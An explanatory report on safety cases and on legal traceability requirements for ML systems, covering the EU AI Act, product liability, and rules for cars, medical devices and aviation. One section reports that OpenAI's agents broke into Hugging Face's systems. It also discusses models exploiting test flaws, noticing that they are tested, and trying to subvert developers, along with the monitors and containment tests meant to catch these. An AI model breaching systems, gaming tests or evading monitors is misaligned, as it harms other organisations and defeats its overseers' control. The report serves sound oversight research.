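Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away anything else. In a hazard analysis, by contrast, they look for ways in which the system is dangerous. Defeaters are meant to answer this objection, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest also writing a counter-case that tries to refute the main claim. But authors who choose their own defeaters can choose easy ones, so this works only if someone with no stake in the release looks for the flaws. The hospital could test its reviewers by planting a flaw in a case and seeing whether they find it.

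The best-known case that nobody scrutinised properly is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that leaking fuel had most probably reached a hot air duct. BAE Systems had prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence a few years before, and a careful one would have revealed the danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, still accepted the work.

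Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and understandable to the people who operate the aircraft. He wanted to call them "risk cases", because the old name encouraged people to start from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. The Nimrod accident shows that having a safety case, and even an independent adviser, does not guarantee scrutiny. It is weaker evidence against the method itself, because an open hazard is a warning that a reader of the case should have acted on.

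There is also little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, but it changed the regulator and much else at the same time, so nobody can isolate their effect. Alternatives such as checklists and compliance with detailed standards lack such evidence too, and serious accidents are too rare for a trial. But researchers could run a smaller experiment in which two groups of reviewers get the same test results, only one group also gets a structured argument, and the researchers count how many planted flaws each group finds. Until someone does this on a reasonable scale, the main reason to require a safety case is that it makes people write down their assumptions, so others can challenge them.

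### Safety cases for training frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, have only recently begun to adopt safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that these developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and that safety cases are one way to do this. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues made a similar argument for the UK's AI Security Institute and listed open questions about the method.

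In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

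The accompanying guidelines cover only training, not later use of a model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would review training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They would also attack their own containment systems to find gaps. A monitoring system would alert someone on call and pause a run before it did harm. Developers would store agents' transcripts where nobody could alter them, so that investigators could rely on them.

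According to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also call for written dissents before a run, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and a search for the root cause after an incident. He considers the plan far better than current practice but doubts that even full implementation would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if it was blocked. That seems right, since Uber's near misses in Tempe could have exposed the weakness in its software before anyone died.

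A list of good practices becomes a safety case only when somebody states how much risk remains and argues that the practices keep the risk at that level. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

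Outside scrutiny has begun, but it concerns the models and safeguards more than the proposal. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four research organisations as assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as describing their work as "complementing our safety cases". Apollo is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and will assess four claims:

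- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not elicit subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims depend on one another. If the monitors could not detect such reasoning, a record with no detected attempts would be poor evidence that none had occurred. Evidence against the claim about detection would therefore also weaken the claim about internal use, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if the claims were independent.

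Critics doubt that the assessors have enough access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessors' team members and chooses which staff they may speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement confirms some of these limits. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen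 the arrangements.

Time is another constraint. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Apollo will publish two reports that describe its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can then explain how the removal weakens its conclusions. OpenAI may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

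## Requirements in standards and law

When an AI company writes its own safety case, it decides which records to keep and who may see them. Laws can require companies to keep or share records that they otherwise wouldn't. The rules on ML-driven systems vary in what must be traceable and who must be able to trace it. Most require companies to keep records, and a few require somebody to look for the cause of a failure.

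### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets its most demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, such as recognising faces at a distance, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the laws listed in Annex I. The hospital's alarm would probably be high-risk as a medical device. In the Act's terms, its manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

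The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The regulation cites delays in producing technical standards and in setting up national authorities to enforce the rules.

Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer, because a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A manufacturer whose alarm keeps poor logs therefore has a reason not to redesign it, even if a redesign would reduce the alarm's errors. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

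### Logs and how long they last

Under *Article 12*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must help the provider and the deployer monitor it.

The article specifies minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as police facial recognition. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act does not specify which data other systems must record, as the appliedAI Institute notes in *Record-keeping*.

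Article 12 arguably requires a log of the score, the threshold and the missing blood result from the night the hospital's alarm stayed silent, because such a log would cover events relevant to risk. It does not clearly require a record of why the manager had raised the threshold, because she made that decision outside the software. The provider's technical documentation has to explain the design, but it will not contain the manager's reasons either. The Act's "traceability of the functioning" is therefore narrower than Kroll's sense of the term, which includes the decisions of the people who build and run a system.

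Providers must keep the logs that are under their control, according to EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, and Article 19 sets a minimum of six months. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, sets the same minimum for deployers, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Both must keep logs for longer if the system's purpose requires it. A hospital that keeps logs for only six months and reviews missed patients once a year will have deleted the logs for half of them by the time of the review. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market.

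Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. A company that follows a European standard officially recognised for the Act can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Two standards on logging are in preparation:

- ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives 14 June 2027 as the planned date of the European version, less than six months before the first high-risk duties apply.
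- prEN 18229-1, a European standard, was still at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the draft that the European standards bodies sent to their members for comment in May 2026.

Developers who want to build logging into a new product now must therefore work from drafts that may still change.

### Human oversight and monitoring

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

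These rules make it possible to find out who was supposed to be in charge, but not whether that person could recognise a mistake. They also cannot help a nurse when the alarm fails to sound. An experiment with planted errors could measure how many an overseer notices, but Article 14 does not require one. The Omnibus also relaxed the related duty on providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, and now requires them only to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

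Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems. At the hospital with two models, such an analysis could have revealed that more patients were missed after the retraining.

The Commission had been due to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. Under the new wording, shown in *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission will instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. According to the regulation's preamble, the template is voluntary, which lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. A voluntary template may also make results from different providers harder to compare.

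### Serious incidents and causal links

The duty to report a serious incident comes closest to requiring a provider to identify a cause. Under *Article 73*, in the European Commission's current text, a provider must report to the authorities as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is ten days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

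Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls gives a low priority to a man having a stroke, and he is left disabled. If good logs let the engineers conclude on the fourth day that the ranking probably delayed the ambulance, the provider must report the incident that day. If poor logs leave them unsure, the provider may wait until the fifteenth day, 11 days later, but must report by then even if the cause is still uncertain. The provider may also send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

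The Act's definition of a serious incident leaves a larger gap. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to serious harm, so a provider that honestly concludes its system played no part has nothing to report. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance treats even an indirect link as sufficient, as when an AI system produces an incorrect medical analysis. The Act required this guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft for consultation on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

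After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action, though Article 73 does not require the investigation to find the cause. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the model immediately might repair the fault but destroy the evidence of it, so an engineer should first save the model, its settings and its training data.

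For medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights. If a patient died because the hospital's alarm did not sound, the manufacturer would report the death under medical-device law, which has similar deadlines.

The postponement does not cover Articles 72 and 73, which formally apply from 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, so it is hard to see how an authority could enforce either article before those rules apply.

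### Product liability when proof is too difficult

The AI Act gives most of these records to companies and authorities. An injured person also needs them to claim compensation. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive (Council of the European Union, 2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, whether or not they were careless. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, including new documents compiled from its data.

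A court must presume that a product was defective in three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question;
- the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use.

The second situation includes products that lack the logging required by law, so a manufacturer that leaves out the logs risks more than a regulator's fine. This part of the directive applies to products sold after 8 December 2026, but Article 12 does not apply to medical devices until August 2028. For about 20 months, a medical device without the required logs will not be in breach of Article 12.

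A further rule deals with failures that nobody can trace. If the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that the product was likely to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of the damage. The court then presumes the rest, and the manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity, and also mentions cases where the claimant would have to explain how an AI system works internally. The claimant must give arguments for why proof is too difficult but does not have to prove that it is.

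The 84-year-old woman whom the alarm missed would therefore not need to identify the parameters behind her score of 0.52, but she would still need to show that the alarm was probably defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Her case alone would not show this. Detection rates by age might, and a court could order the manufacturer to compile them.

Suppose ten patients come to harm after an alarm stays silent, and each loses €100,000. The available evidence makes it 70 per cent likely, for each patient, that a defect caused the harm. On average the defect harmed seven of them, but nobody can tell which seven. National courts often require a high degree of probability, say 90 per cent, whereas anything over 50 per cent might count as "likely". If the manufacturer could have kept detailed logs that identified the seven, it would pay:

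| | No detailed logs | Detailed logs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard of proof | €0 | €700,000 |
| Presumption for excessive difficulty | €1,000,000 | €700,000 |

Under the ordinary standard, the manufacturer saves €700,000 by keeping no logs, and the patients bear the whole cost of the untraceable failures. Under the presumption, missing logs cost the manufacturer €300,000, so it has a reason to invest in finding causes. If the evidence makes a defect only 40 per cent likely, that incentive disappears, because without logs no patient could meet even the lower standard. The presumption for missing legally required logs may help in that case.

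Two other rules reduce the need to find the exact cause. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the patient can claim from the maker of the component or the maker of the product. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates or machine learning under its control. It can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect.

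Member states must pass national laws to put the directive into effect by 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Baird (2026) found that with fewer than four months left, three of the 27 member states had completed their laws and twelve more had drafts. The European Justice Forum, which represents businesses, wants the Commission to clarify the presumptions. Participants at a meeting it held in March 2026 warned that inconsistent national laws would split the single market and increase the risk of litigation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

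### Road vehicles

The AI Act's logging and oversight duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The EU is to add these duties through each sector's own laws, and the Omnibus moved machinery into the same group.

Car makers also follow voluntary standards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a gap in the specification or a limit on the system's performance. They then change the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable, and test for hazardous situations they had not thought of. In Uber's case, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk would have been a triggering condition, because the software did not assign a goal to such pedestrians. Engineers who follow the standard look for causes before an accident, but they are not required to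 trace a model's behaviour to particular parameters.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI components, including their training data. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product and measurements to detect when a claim in the safety case is no longer true.

Data recorders help investigators after a crash. UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping, requires a recorder that logs when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. Each entry is timestamped and can be matched to the software version in use. The memory must hold 2,500 entries, about six months of use by the regulation's estimate.

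These entries show whether the driver or the system was in control, which matters for liability, but not what the system perceived. In Tempe, such a recorder would have shown that the software was driving, but not how it misread Elaine Herzberg's movements, which investigators learned from Uber's own logs. Ordinary event data recorders add speed and braking in the seconds before a crash. They do not record why the software braked or failed to brake.

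### Medical devices

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

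A plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and evaluate and release the new version. For the hospital's alarm, a plan might allow retraining on records from new hospitals if the new version detects at least 80 per cent of deteriorations in every age group. The manufacturer could not use the plan to release a version that failed this test, or to make a change that the plan did not describe, such as using the alarm for children.

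The plan links every new version to its data, its test and a criterion that the manufacturer set before it knew the result. It does not require anyone to explain why the old version failed. The strength of the evidence from a passed test also depends on how many times the manufacturer may try. Suppose a version that is slightly too weak has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the manufacturer trains ten such versions and tests each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, or require stronger evidence after each failure.

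### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first detailed regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works with them in a team. EASA planned a second proposal to fit the first one's specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

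The proposal builds on a 2024 concept paper in which EASA distinguished two kinds of explanation. Pilots and air traffic controllers need one they can use while they work. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need one during development or after a flight, when they have more time to understand the system's behaviour. For this second group, EASA asked applicants to provide a means of recording the operational data needed to explain what the system did and how it interacted with its users.

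The requirement goes beyond recording who was in control, because the data must be sufficient for an explanation. It is also harder to satisfy, because an applicant can check that a recorder stores every input and output but may not know whether they explain a particular failure until it occurs. An exercise with planted faults, like the hospital's, would provide some evidence beforehand.

The Omnibus will affect the final rules. When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including logging and human oversight. The new machinery rules must also reflect the Act's articles on keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting incidents. Aviation already has independent state investigators whose job is to find the causes of serious accidents and prevent them from happening again.

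| Sector and requirement | What people can trace | Who can use it | Does it require a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: ISO 21448 | Conditions that could lead to hazardous behaviour | Manufacturer and its assessors | Yes, for possible failures before release |
| Cars: UN Regulation 157 recorder | Who or what was in control, and the software version | Authorities and others whom national law allows | No |
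| US medical devices: change control plan | Each planned change and its test results | Manufacturer and the FDA | No |
| European aviation: proposed AI specifications | The system's behaviour and its interaction with users | Engineers, certifiers and investigators | The data must support an explanation, and separate law requires accident investigations |

### Compliance and the quality of reports

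Nobody can yet measure how well companies comply with the AI Act's main high-risk duties, because these do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Accounts of their preparations are mostly opinion. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. It argues that they need a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervention, someone to refer problems to, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It also lists a lack of proof of monitoring and log retention as a common problem. Azarang similarly found that few AI platforms record approvals by default.

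The consultation paper reproduced in Pharma Deutschland's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* says incident reporting is meant to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns. Whether it can do this depends on how providers judge causation. Suppose two providers each learn of 20 serious injuries among people whose emergency calls their systems ranked too low. The first has good logs, rules out its system as a cause in 15 cases and reports the other five. The second has poor logs and cannot rule its system out in any case. It reports all 20 if it is cautious and none if it treats the lack of proof as a reason not to report. These totals depend on the providers' logs and their caution, so an authority that compared them could easily misjudge which system was more dangerous.

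Even consistent reports would not be enough to calculate a system's failure rate per use, because that also requires the number of uses. Article 73 also does not cover near misses like those in Tempe, whereas US crash reports on driverless cars include even very minor scrapes.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Companies object that the rules cost too much, especially for small firms. The European Union acknowledged in the Omnibus that late standards had made the burden heavier than expected. Besides postponing the duties, it extended some concessions to medium-sized companies and told the Commission to explain how makers of regulated products can fit AI checks into their existing quality systems. Storing logs is cheap for a system like the hospital's alarm. Scoring 500 patients every hour for a year produces 4.38 million entries, which at a kilobyte each would take up less than 5 gigabytes.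 Paying staff to document, test and monitor the system costs more. Storing everything from a car with several cameras would be expensive, which is one reason to record only selected events.

Logs also threaten privacy. The hospital's logs contain health data on every patient, most of whom will never come to harm. Data-protection law can limit how long the hospital keeps the logs, and the hospital can replace names with codes and restrict who can link the codes back to names. EU rules on event data recorders in cars go further. They require the data to be anonymous and let authorities use it only for accident research and analysis. But removing personal details can hide failures that affect one group. The Omnibus therefore lets more providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

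Manufacturers also fear that disclosure will reveal their trade secrets, and Baird reports concern about confidential communications with lawyers. The Product Liability Directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and its preamble rules out unspecific searches. Courts can restrict who sees a document, admit only a few people to a hearing or release a redacted transcript. These measures protect the manufacturer while still giving the patient access to evidence. But a court may then decide her case on evidence that no other hospital sees, so hospitals using the same alarm will learn about the defect only if the manufacturer or a regulator tells them.
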